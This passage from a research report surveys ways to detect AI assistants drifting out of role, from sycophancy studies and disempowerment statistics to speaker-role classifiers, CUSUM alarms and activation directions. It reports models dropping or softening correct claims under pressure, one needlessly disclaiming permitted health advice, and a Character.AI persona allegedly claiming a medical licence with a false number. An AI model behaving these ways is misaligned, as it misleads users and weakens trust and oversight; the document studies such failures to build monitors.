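| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All |
| Established knowledge | Whether experts would agree | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations and advice |
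| Role | The right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
| Accountability | Whether the advice is responsible | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

The 210 questions included 70 about facts, 70 asking for explanations and 70 asking for advice, divided equally among health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. Three kinds of challenge suited the factual questions, three suited the explanations and five suited the advice. Each challenge had a mild, a medium and a strong version, which makes 70 × (3 + 3 + 5) × 3 = 2,310 scenarios. The researchers ran 14 models on all of them and collected 32,340 replies.

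An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then coded each reply on four layers.

| Layer | Options | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the claim | Kept, softened, dropped or replaced | 65.0% kept, 18.4% softened, 15.1% dropped, 1.5% replaced |
| Where authority lies | With the model, with an outside expert or source, or with the user | 75.0% with the model |
| How the model treats the user | Validates, stays neutral or pushes back | 85.1% validate, 2.3% push back |
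| What supports the reply | Bare assertion, reasoning, a general appeal to authority, or a named source | 55.9% reasoning, 12.0% a named source |

#### Apologies that change nothing

Since 85.1 per cent of replies validated the user and 65.0 per cent kept the claim, at least half did both. The judge also recorded explicit apologies in 32.7 per cent of replies. Of the replies with an apology, 58.7 per cent kept the original claim, compared with 68.1 per cent of those without one. About one in five of all replies apologised and then repeated the claim. In one example, a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model told the user they were right, apologised for its error, and gave the date as 1989 again.

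The rate of apologies rose from 22.5 per cent for mild challenges to 42.4 per cent for strong ones. The researchers conclude that an apology mostly repairs the relationship and is an unreliable sign that the model has changed its answer.

In the Berlin Wall conversation, the model apologised without changing its answer. Someone who writes "You're absolutely right, I apologise" appears to give up their authority on the matter, so a detector that counted such phrases would record a shift, although the model still presented itself as the one who knew the date. A detector that only checked whether the answer had changed would correctly find no shift, but it would miss that the user might read the apology as a correction.

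#### Passing authority to a professional

Models seldom deferred to an outside expert or source when they answered factual questions (5.7 per cent) or gave explanations (3.0 per cent), but they did so in 28.3 per cent of replies giving advice. The rate was 57.3 per cent for health advice, 49.4 per cent for legal advice and 32.7 per cent for financial advice, often because the model recommended a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. For advice on politics and religion, where there is no obvious professional to recommend, the rate was about 14 per cent overall.

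The researchers coded only the final reply on this layer, and every conversation included a challenge. The 57.3 per cent therefore does not measure how often a challenge makes a model step back, since the model may already have recommended a doctor in its first answer. To measure a role shift, a developer would have to code authority in both answers and run some conversations in which the user asks a neutral follow-up question instead.

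Comparing different challenges gives better evidence of their effect. When users gave reasons to doubt the model's right to advise, models kept their advice an average of 6.7 percentage points less often than they did overall. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 72B kept its advice 26.4 points less often, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept its advice slightly more often.

One model suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen. When challenged, it apologised and wrote that, as an AI language model, it was "not authorized to provide medical advice". Either the suggestion or the disclaimer was out of role, and telling which requires a role record as well as the conversation. If the developer allows the assistant to give general health information, the suggestion was proper and the disclaimer described the role wrongly.

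#### How well the coders agreed

An expert labelled 320 of the replies, and the judge's labels agreed with the expert's at an average kappa of 0.67 across the four layers. A second expert labelled 100 of the same replies and agreed with the first at 0.58. The judge agreed more closely with the first expert than the second expert did, but this was on a larger sample and doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than a person.

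| What was coded | Kappa, judge and first expert | Kappa, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit apology | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| How the model treats the user | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Where authority lies | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| What supports the reply | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| What happens to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Coders agreed almost perfectly about apologies, which are visible in the words, but much less about who held authority. Similarly, the annotators of the chess discussions agreed more about hedging than about whether a message suited an agent's role. A team that chooses its measures by how well coders agree could therefore count apologies without measuring authority at all.

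The figure of 65 per cent for kept claims is uncertain because it depends on telling kept claims from softened ones. When both experts agreed on what had happened to a claim, the judge matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time. The match rate rose to 85.2 per cent after the researchers merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced". The merged figures are therefore safer to report. Models kept or softened their claims in 83.4 per cent of replies and dropped or replaced them in 16.6 per cent.

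#### What the challenges leave out

The researchers took the challenges from templates and used them whether or not the model's answer was right. Two other models judged about 96 per cent of the first answers to factual questions correct, so a model that kept its claim on these questions was usually right to do so. The researchers had no equivalent check for explanations or advice, so they don't judge which replies were appropriate. They point out that the same reply can be responsible in one setting and evasive in another.

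Each conversation also ended after a single challenge. Real users may persist, like those in Erdal's thesis who pursued an error over several turns. A model that keeps its position after one challenge may abandon it after several. All the conversations were in English, and companies have since replaced the newest models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The differences between models didn't correspond to their size or capability, so a developer can't assume that a newer model handles challenges the same way or better.

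### Users who hand over their judgement

Some users let an assistant decide for them instead of challenging it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, as part of a study of disempowerment. They define people as disempowered when they come to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

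Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on several scales, three of which concern authority. Another program grouped and summarised the results, so the researchers didn't read individual conversations.

| Level | Treating the AI as an authority | Value judgements | Decisions and actions |
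|---|---|---|---|
| None | The user treats it as a tool or a peer | It helps the user work out their own values | The user stays in control |
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | The user occasionally asks its opinion | "should I send this now?" |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | The user regularly lets it judge right and wrong | The user often asks "what should I do" |
| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | "I only trust your ethical guidance" | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

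The first of these scales measures what the researchers call authority projection, which they treated as something that may make disempowerment more likely. They used the other two to rate only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows a user's values or what the user did next.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgements, 1 in 6,000 for decisions and actions, and 1 in 3,900 for authority projection. Mild cases for value judgements and actions were much more common, at about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

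These rates don't measure role failure, because users have the right to delegate decisions. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and Anthropic describes users as voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude as going along with it. To find role failures among these conversations, a coder would have to check whether the user had handed over the particular decision and whether the developer allowed the assistant to make it. A user saying "I trust you" is weak evidence that they have delegated a decision such as whether to end their relationship.

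Some users regretted what they had delegated. In about 270 conversations (0.018 per cent), there were signs that a user had acted against their own values with Claude's help. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Larsen's interviewees also disowned wording they had approved, but their emails were fictional. The true rate is probably higher, since a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation.

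User ratings are a poor substitute for coding. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate fell below average only when the conversation showed that a user had already acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. A detector trained to treat liked answers as good would therefore miss many of the conversations it was meant to find.

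#### Errors in the ratings

Severe authority projection was about twice as common as moderate, although severe cases were the rarest on every other scale. The words "Master" and "servant" may partly explain this. The researchers sorted 539 conversations flagged by the classifier according to the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. In the second most common group, users had placed themselves above Claude, for example by requiring it to call them "Master", and the classifier had mistaken the direction of the hierarchy.

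The published check on the ratings is also lenient. Over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass this test on all except those that people had rated "severe".

In these results, for both value judgements and actions, most flagged conversations stayed at a similar level throughout. A detector that compares late messages with early ones would therefore find no change in an assistant that gave moral verdicts from the start. Comparing each message with the role record would avoid this problem.

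### Claims of professional standing

Users also assign professional roles to assistants. Sharma and colleagues found about 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe emotional attachment, in which the role users most often gave Claude was substitute therapist. A user can treat an assistant as a therapist without the assistant claiming to be one. The assistant can go further by working through a diagnosis as a therapist would, or by stating that it has a licence. Of these behaviours, only the licence claim is easy to find with a keyword search.

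Disclaimers have become too rare to be much use for detecting a change in an assistant's role. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou reported in 2025 that the share of language models' answers to medical questions with a disclaimer had fallen from about 26 per cent in 2022 to about 1 per cent in 2025. If nearly all answers lack a disclaimer, its absence doesn't show whether an assistant is explaining a medicine or has begun to prescribe it. An assistant may also give a disclaimer and then prescribe anyway, so including one doesn't prove that it is keeping to its proper role.

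#### California's law on professional titles

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends the state's bans on falsely using health professionals' titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It also forbids any "term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system's advertising or operation that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, so a chatbot that calls itself a doctor five times in one conversation could produce five violations.

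A developer could find many of these violations by searching for protected titles outside stories and quotations. But the law is about what a system's wording implies. An assistant that diagnosed a rash and recommended a prescription drug, without using a title or suggesting that a human was involved, might comply with it and still exceed its role.

The California Board of Psychology, which licenses psychologists, interprets the law more broadly. According to its *Legislative Advisory*, the law covers clinical terminology and any other representation that could lead a consumer to believe that an AI system is acting as a licensed professional. The board plans to act against any use of AI that could mislead the public about the source of health advice. Its investigators may examine chatbots as well as websites and advertising, and it can send cease-and-desist letters, issue citations or take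 formal disciplinary action.

California's legislators also considered SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care that would have banned companies from advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*). The governor vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

#### The Pennsylvania lawsuit

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose platform Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters. The state relied on its decades-old Medical Practice Act rather than a law written for AI, according to *No AI Law, No Problem*, an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris. No court had ruled on the allegations when the firm published it.

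The case concerns a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it allegedly replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also allegedly claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to Cooley (2026), another law firm.

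A program that counted hedges could misclassify that reply as cautious because it contains "well" and "technically". But in the next sentence, the assistant claims both a profession and the right to make a medical decision.

The user who created Emilie described the character as a psychiatrist, and anyone who chose to talk to it could see that description. That user could permit the chatbot to play a psychiatrist but not to practise as one. A coder could reasonably record the whole conversation as permitted role-play if both sides treated it as fiction, but the investigator was asking about real treatment. A role record for such a character would need to include a rule that the role-play ends when a user asks for actual medical help.

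## Labelling roles automatically across many conversations

A keyword search misses a chatbot that starts to act as a doctor without using the title. To catch that change across a million conversations, a developer needs a program that reads each message and labels its role. Researchers have built such programs for radio presenters, therapists, doctors and students, and more recently for chatbots. Nearly all of these programs label roles that people legitimately hold, so a developer has to adapt them to detect role failures.

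### Recognising a speaker's role from the words

Speaker role recognition means working out which role each person in a conversation has, such as host or guest. In 2000, one of the first systems sorted segments of radio broadcasts into three speaker roles by their content and length. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 36 per cent. A later system for broadcast news was also about 80 per cent accurate at separating anchors, reporters and other speakers, but this is less impressive because always answering "anchor" would have been right about half the time. Comparing accuracy with a baseline matters even more when detecting role failures. If an assistant keeps its role in 99 per cent of its messages, a detector that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate.

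#### Comparing perplexity

Another method trains a separate language model on the words of each role and checks which model predicts a new text better. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text less surprising. For a text of *N* words to which the model gives probability *P*:

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a model trained on what hotel guests say gives "The room is confirmed for Friday" a perplexity of 50, and a model trained on what staff say gives it 40. The method would label the sentence "hotel", but with little confidence, since a guest might also say it.

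Flemotomos, Georgiou and Narayanan (2019), in *Linguistically Aided Speaker Diarization Using Speaker Role Information*, used perplexity to tell therapists from patients in recorded counselling sessions. Their models predicted each word from the two before it, and they measured confidence by the gap between the two perplexities. With human transcripts and hand-marked changes of speaker, the words alone gave an error rate of 13.0 per cent, counting speech the system missed or credited to the wrong person. When a program split the transcripts into sentences instead, the rate rose to 20.1 per cent, because many sentences were too short to reveal a role. It reached 27.1 per cent on machine transcripts with a word error rate of about 40 per cent.

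The researchers used the labelled sentences to build an average voice profile for each person, then matched each part of the recording to a person by voice. Combining many sentences largely cancelled out mistakes about single ones. With human transcripts, the error rate fell to 7.7 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for a system that used only sound.

Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies*, built the perplexity method into a system that rates therapists' skills. They used it to process 4,268 sessions at a university counselling centre. The system pools everything each speaker says before choosing a role. This works because the therapist remains the therapist for the whole session, but it would hide a role shift. If a booking agent spoke for the guest in eight messages and for the hotel in two,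 the system would probably still label the pooled text "guest".

Rare roles can also be lost when they are merged with other roles. *Automated Empathy Detection for Oncology Encounters* (2020) applied the method to cancer consultations, where family and friends spoke only 5 per cent of the words. The method repeatedly mislabelled them as patients, so the researchers counted them as patients. A developer with few examples of an assistant acting as a companion might likewise merge that role with another, and could then no longer detect a shift into companionship.

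#### Neural classifiers

Zolensky, Jang and colleagues, in *Speaker Role Identification in Clinical Conversations*, trained BERT to label doctors, patients and medical assistants in 117 transcripts of clinic visits. They report 95 per cent accuracy, but this depends on the input the model was given.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One utterance | 73% |
| The utterance and the one before it | 82% |
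| Both, with correct speaker numbers | 95% |
| Both, with half the speaker numbers reassigned at random | 86% |

Always answering "patient" would have been right about 49 per cent of the time. The speaker numbers, such as "speaker 2", show which utterances come from the same person. The researchers produced them by numbering the true roles in each transcript. If the numbering followed a regular order, for example because the medical assistant usually spoke first, the number itself could have been a clue to the role.

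Speaker numbers could make a shift detector worse, because a model that learns to recognise "speaker 2" as the doctor is less likely to detect when speaker 2 stops talking like one. To test whether an assistant still sounds like an assistant, it is better to hide the speaker labels and predict the role from the words alone. The 82 per cent result is therefore a better guide than the 95 per cent one. After the roles are predicted, the developer can restore the labels and look for messages whose predicted role doesn't match the party that wrote them.

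In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) later used this kind of classifier on 1,108 visits from the same collection of recordings. They cite the 95 per cent figure, but their own transcripts came from speech recognition software with an average word error rate of 45 per cent, though they think this overstates the errors. They don't report how accurate the role labels were on those transcripts. Chat logs avoid transcription errors because they contain the exact words.

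Predicting a change of role before it happens is much harder. *Interview* (2020), a study of media interviews, tested whether BERT could predict from the conversation so far if the next sentence would come from the other role. Its F1 score, which combines the share of changes it caught with the share of its predicted changes that were right, was 63.2 without speaker labels and 66.1 with them. The researchers considered the score without labels hardly better than guessing. These were ordinary changes between host and guest, and an unauthorised shift might be even less predictable. A developer who wants to prevent role failures should therefore check each message after the assistant drafts it and before the software sends it.

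### Tagging what each message does

A dialogue act is what someone does by saying something, such as asking, offering or accepting. DAMSL (Dialogue Act Markup in Several Layers), a scheme from the 1990s, lets a coder label one utterance with several acts. The international standard ISO 24617-2 also records who performed each act and whom they addressed. Someone coding roles would also have to record whom the speaker was acting for.

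Language models can now do much of this tagging. Ravi, David and colleagues (2025) review several attempts in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*. In one, ChatGPT recognised acceptances and refusals well but counteroffers poorly. This matters for an agent that negotiates, because "We can do £450" may be a counteroffer that the customer never approved.

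#### Acts in conversations with an assistant

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied conversations between people and an assistant running on GPT-5.5. The participants solved a puzzle from Connect Four or Othello with the assistant's help, then solved similar puzzles alone. The researchers told the assistant to act as a coach but allowed it to give the answer when someone asked. Three language models tagged every message from both sides, and the researchers kept the tags that a majority chose.

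| Act | Who performs it | Kappa, models' majority and a human coder |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the solution | User | 0.94 |
| Thinking aloud | User | 0.62 |
| Naming the best move | Assistant | 0.81 |
| Describing the board | Assistant | 0.51 |

The three models agreed with each other more than with the person when labelling thinking aloud, with a kappa among themselves of 0.81 in Connect Four and 0.75 in Othello. Models may misapply a rule in the same way, so a developer still needs to check their labels against people's even when the models agree.

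A pair of tags can reveal more about a role than either tag alone. In Othello, the odds that the assistant named the best move were about 13 times as high when the user had asked for the solution. The assistant's instructions allowed those answers. A developer could list the turns where the assistant named the move without a request just before it, then check whether the user had asked earlier. Turns with no earlier request would be possible shifts from coach to player.

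The researchers also edited some of the users' messages and reran them with the same board and conversation history. When they turned a message into a direct request for the next move, all four assistant models became more likely to answer directly. This supports the idea that users can push an assistant towards a new role.

#### Tags for permission

Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues automated a coding scheme for therapy sessions that has separate codes for advising with permission and advising without it. "Would it be all right if I suggested something?" is an example of advising with permission, and "I recommend that you attend 90 meetings in 90 days" is an example of advising without it. A role coder needs a similar distinction between proposing and deciding.

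People found these codes hard to apply consistently. Two or three coders worked on each of 14 sessions, and the researchers compared how often each coder used each code. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95 for open questions but only 0.42 for advice without permission and 0.54 for advice with permission, which the coders seldom used. The researchers then merged both kinds of advice with confronting, directing, warning and raising concerns. Alpha for the merged group was 0.61, but a system trained on it can't detect whether the therapist asked first. Developers should not merge the codes to improve agreement if the detector is meant to identify permission.

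### Language models that apply a codebook

A developer can give an LLM judge the written coding rules and have it label messages, instead of training a classifier. The echoing study did this with GPT-4o. The method needs few labelled examples, though the developer still needs some to test it.

Na and Feng (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data*, had language models label 5,676 utterances from student discussions by what each one did, such as asking or agreeing, and by the activity it belonged to, such as planning or evaluating. Single models agreed well with people on what an utterance did (kappa of about 0.86), but only moderately on the activity (0.52 to 0.59). The activity, like a role, often depends on the surrounding conversation.

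The researchers improved the activity labels in two steps. They asked three models for five answers each and took the most common answer, which raised kappa to 0.64. Then GPT-4o compared each utterance with the next. If the two formed a pair, such as a question and its answer, but had different labels, the model reconsidered the label. This raised kappa to 0.83. On a separate test set, kappa was 0.80 with one human coder and 0.84 with the other.

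Copying this procedure for roles would be risky. A question and its answer normally belong to the same activity, so a mismatch is probably a coding error. But if an assistant speaks as its user for one message, the mismatch is the failure to be detected, and a consistency check might remove it from the labels. Na and Feng also had GPT-4o rewrite unclear utterances before coding them. It expanded the word "validate" into "I think validation is about applying", which was what the student meant. A similar rewrite of "Fine, book it" could add a "we" or an "I", and the coder would then be judging who was speaking from a word the rewriter added.

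#### How much of the conversation to show

Giving a model more context does not always improve its labels. Ravi and colleagues asked models to identify which earlier remark each utterance in a group discussion was continuing. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of only 0.10 when it labelled a whole transcript at once, but 0.67 when it saw ten utterances at a time and labelled only the last. The shorter version also gave it the links for the earlier utterances, so length was not the only difference. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, did about equally well both ways. Newer models may handle long transcripts better, but a developer should test this before giving them whole conversations.

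GPT-4.1 was good at linking questions to answers (kappa 0.90) but poor at recognising a change of topic (0.26). A role shift is also a change, so a judge that does well on average could still be poor at recognising the shifts a detector has to find.

A ten-message window may leave out permission that the user gave in the first message or last month. The developer can put the role record and a dated list of permissions at the top of every window, so that the judge can assess authority without reading hundreds of messages. A person or another program has to keep that list accurate.

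The judge may also be more accurate on some conversations, or parts of them, than on others. In *SocialLM* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models scored 20 social behaviours in clinical conversations, and their performance varied with the patient's race and the part of the visit. If a role judge is less accurate near the end of conversations, its labels could show a shift when only its error rate has changed.

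### Adviser, assistant or companion

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to label a chatbot's role turn by turn. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days. Participants requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated their chat histories. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns (a user message and ChatGPT's reply) from December 2022 to January 2026. The main analysis covers about 756,000 turns from January 2023 to October 2025.

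GPT-4o read each conversation and labelled every turn with one of three roles. The researchers defined the roles by the balance of power between the user and ChatGPT.

| Role | ChatGPT's position | Share of turns | Common topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Above the user, offering expertise | 47.6% | Health, finance |
| Assistant | Below the user, carrying out tasks | 38.1% | Drafting emails, translation and other language tasks |
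| Companion | Equal to the user, talking socially | 14.2% | Role-play, mental health |

The label records how the user treats ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT has left its proper role. Someone who asks about a rash is treating it as an adviser, and a careful answer may be what its developer intended. Role-play accounts for 43.3 per cent of the companion category, and users are entitled to ask for it. To find failures, a coder would have to compare the turns with a role record and read what ChatGPT did in each role.

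#### The growth of companionship

Companion use grew after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Around then, about 40 per cent of participants had at least one companion turn in a month, and by mid-2025 nearly 70 per cent did. Companion conversations also grew to about the same length as other conversations. When people spoke to ChatGPT aloud, 35.2 per cent of turns were companion turns, compared with 13.7 per cent when they didn't.

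The rise from 40 to 70 per cent should be read with some caution, because people who use ChatGPT more have more chances to get at least one companion label, including a wrong one. If GPT-4o mislabelled 1 per cent of non-companion turns, someone with 50 such turns in a month would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false companion label, and someone with 100 would have a 63 per cent chance. Participants averaged roughly 115 turns a month over the whole period, so false labels could affect the reported rise.

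The average share of companion turns per participant is a safer measure, and it also rose, from 5.7 per cent in May 2024 to 9.1 per cent by mid-2025. Both figures are below the 14.2 per cent for all turns together, so a minority of heavy users probably produced a large part of the companion turns.

The study also found that the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features, such as "I" or "I am glad", rose from about 30 to 60 per cent after mid-2024. The share of users' messages that treated it as human stayed between 20 and 30 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model's style changed more than its users did. But the rise does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT left its role more often, because an assistant can say "I" without doing so.

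ChatGPT also began to direct conversations more by ending its replies with a question or suggestion. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of these rose from about 11 to almost 50 per cent. Users followed them most often in companion conversations. This is not a failure of authority either, because the user still makes the decision, but a developer might want to know which role ChatGPT is in when users follow its questions or suggestions.

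#### How reliable the labels are

Two of the researchers labelled the roles in a random sample of 50 conversations (262 turns), and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.78, and GPT-4o matched the final labels 72 per cent of the time. Karnam and colleagues say the agreement and accuracy scores were close across their labelling tasks, and infer that the work was almost as hard for people as for the model.

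For the role labels, this comparison makes the model look closer to the human coders than it is, because kappa subtracts chance agreement and accuracy does not. If the sample had the same mix of roles as the whole dataset, two coders would agree by chance about 39 per cent of the time. The human coders' kappa of 0.78 would then correspond to about 87 per cent raw agreement, compared with the model's 72 per cent accuracy. The model's accuracy would correspond to a kappa of about 0.54.

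That error rate is tolerable for estimating how common each role is, provided the errors roughly balance, but it is much too high for detecting shifts from changes in label. Conversations in the dataset average six turns. If the role never changes and each label has an independent 72 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.72⁶, or about 14 per cent. Nearly all the other 86 per cent of conversations would falsely appear to contain a shift. Karnam and colleagues labelled single turns to capture shifts within conversations, but their published results concern months, topics and types of use.

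### Turning labels into a shift detector

A detector can avoid most of these false alarms if it adds up evidence over several messages. It first needs a score for each message. The log-likelihood ratio compares how well two roles explain the message:

ratio = ln *P*(message | other role) − ln *P*(message | intended role)

A positive ratio favours the other role, and a negative one favours the intended role. The two perplexity models provide the probabilities directly. "The room is confirmed for Friday" has six words, with a perplexity of 50 under the guest model and 40 under the hotel model, so its ratio is 6 × ln(50/40), or about 1.3.

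A classifier can also provide the ratio. If its training data contained equal numbers of guest and hotel messages, and it gives a message an 80 per cent chance of coming from a hotel and 20 per cent from a guest, the ratio is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the messages it scores at 80 per cent come from hotels.

The detector then keeps a running sum, *S*, which starts at 0:

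*S* = max(0, previous *S* + ratio − 0.3)

It raises an alarm when *S* reaches 3. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", and factories have long used it to detect when a machine starts to malfunction. The 0.3 and the 3 are only illustrative, as are the following numbers, which could come from five messages that a guest's booking agent sends to a hotel.

| Agent's message | Ratio | Previous *S* + ratio − 0.3 | New *S* |
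|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 (alarm) |

No single message is conclusive, but a hotel is about 49 times as likely as a guest to write all three of the last messages, if each counts as separate evidence. *S* was last at 0 after the second message, so the shift probably began with the third.

The sum never falls below 0, so an agent can't build up credit by behaving well. Without that rule, the sum would have fallen to −2.6 after the first two messages and risen only to 0.4 by the fifth. Subtracting 0.3 for each message keeps small, accidental signs of the other role from adding up. For example, a message with a ratio of 0.2 lowers the sum by 0.1.

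#### What this does to false alarms

The same method works with imperfect labels like those in InVivoGPT. Suppose the labeller is right 72 per cent of the time and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong roles, at 14 per cent each. The label "companion" is then about five times as likely when ChatGPT is a companion as when it is an assistant, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.72/0.14), or 1.6. The label "assistant" gives −1.6, and "adviser" gives 0.

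One mistaken "companion" label raises the sum to 1.3, and a correct "assistant" label brings it back to 0. Triggering the alarm takes at least three "companion" labels. In a six-turn conversation where ChatGPT remains an assistant, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.3 per cent. With a second sum for shifts to adviser, the chance is at most 2.5 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a detector that flags every change of label. The true rate would be higher because real errors tend to come in runs, since a joking user may confuse the labeller several times in a row.

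A detector that needed three suspicious replies would usually be too late to stop the booking, because agents in the echoing study typically began to echo near the end of the conversation.

The running sum is also bad at catching a failure that lasts for one message. If "Yes, go ahead and send it" had a ratio of 2.5, the sum would rise to 2.2, which would not trigger an alarm, and the assistant would send the email. A developer needs a separate rule for these failures, such as requiring a logged message from the user before the software sends or buys anything.

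#### Setting it up

The developer can choose the alarm level by running the detector on conversations people have checked and found free of role failures. A higher level gives fewer false alarms but slower detection of real failures. Even when the false alarm rate is low, false alarms can outnumber real failures if failures are rare.

A 300-word email could set off the alarm by itself, because each extra word adds to the ratio and neighbouring words often repeat the same evidence. The developer can limit how much any one message contributes, and should leave drafts and quotations out of the sum.

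The stage of the conversation also matters because closing a deal involves more service language. In *Who Plays Which Role When?*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern among people, using eight communication roles to study 6,307 messages from 18 student teams. Different roles peaked at different moments, and students took on a wider range of roles as their projects progressed. It is therefore better to compare an agent's closing messages with closing messages from agents that kept their role.

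When a user asks for a role-play, the developer should change the intended role to the requested one and reset the sum to 0. Otherwise the detector will raise an alarm because the assistant did what the user asked. The detector has to switch back to the original role when the exercise ends, or it will miss an assistant that stays in character.

### Where to find suitable conversations

A detector that needs several messages must be trained on long conversations, but the best-known public collections consist mostly of short ones. WildChat contains conversations that users of a free chatbot service agreed to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations from a website where people could try and compare 25 language models.

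| Collection | Conversations | Average turns per conversation | What a coder can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 4.7 million | 1.7 | Usually one conversation per person |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | About 2 | Mostly separate, short conversations |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 | 6.0 | One person's chats over about two years |

The figures for WildChat and InVivoGPT come from Karnam and colleagues. They found that nearly 95 per cent of WildChat's users had only one conversation. Even among its most active users, conversations averaged 2.6 turns. An assistant that replies only once can speak from the wrong role, but it can't change roles between replies. WildChat is large enough to contain many long conversations, which a developer can select, as Erdal did when looking for users who pursued an error. The selected conversations will not be typical, so they are useful for training a detector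 but not for estimating how often assistants fail.

Donated histories give a coder more context, since a permission given last month may appear in an earlier conversation. The InVivoGPT files also record when each message was written and which model replied. Most of the conversations took place before the donors knew about the study, so they had less reason to behave differently. But the donors were heavy users who were willing to share their chats. The researchers also promised not to share the data and to delete it within three years of finishing the project, so other teams would have to collect their own.

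Even a full chat history may lack the settings and saved memories that would show an apparent failure was allowed. All three collections also consist mainly of people talking to a chatbot, with few, if any, messages that an assistant sent to a hotel or a landlord on someone's behalf. A developer of a booking agent will therefore need logs from the product itself.

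## Comparing text markers with signals inside the model

Product logs record what a model wrote, but a developer who runs the model can also read the numbers it computes while writing. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that distinguish an assistant's ordinary replies from role-play, and the user's side of a conversation from the assistant's. These patterns could provide a second measure of role alongside pronouns, hedges and other text markers, but they are worth measuring only if they reveal something the text doesn't.

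### Activations and directions

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These depend on the token and everything before it, including the speaker labels, so "Yes, go ahead and send it" produces different activations under the tenant's label than under the assistant's.

To find a direction, researchers collect activations from two kinds of text, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two kinds of text have in common mostly cancels out. Suppose that each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for ordinary replies and (1, 5) for role-play. The direction is the difference, (3, −4), and its length is 5. A new reply with the activation (2, 3) then has this position along it:

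position = (2 × 3 + 3 × (−4)) / 5 = −1.2

On the same scale, ordinary replies average 1.6 and role-play averages −3.4, so the new reply is slightly closer to role-play.

Researchers can also add some of the direction to the model's activations while it is writing, which they call steering. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction probably helps produce it and doesn't just accompany it.

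### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this method to measure how far a model has moved from its usual manner as an assistant. They studied three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. An LLM judge picked out the replies in which the model had fully adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then averaged across roles and subtracted the result from the model's average when it answered the same questions as itself:

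Assistant Axis = average of ordinary replies − average of fully role-playing replies

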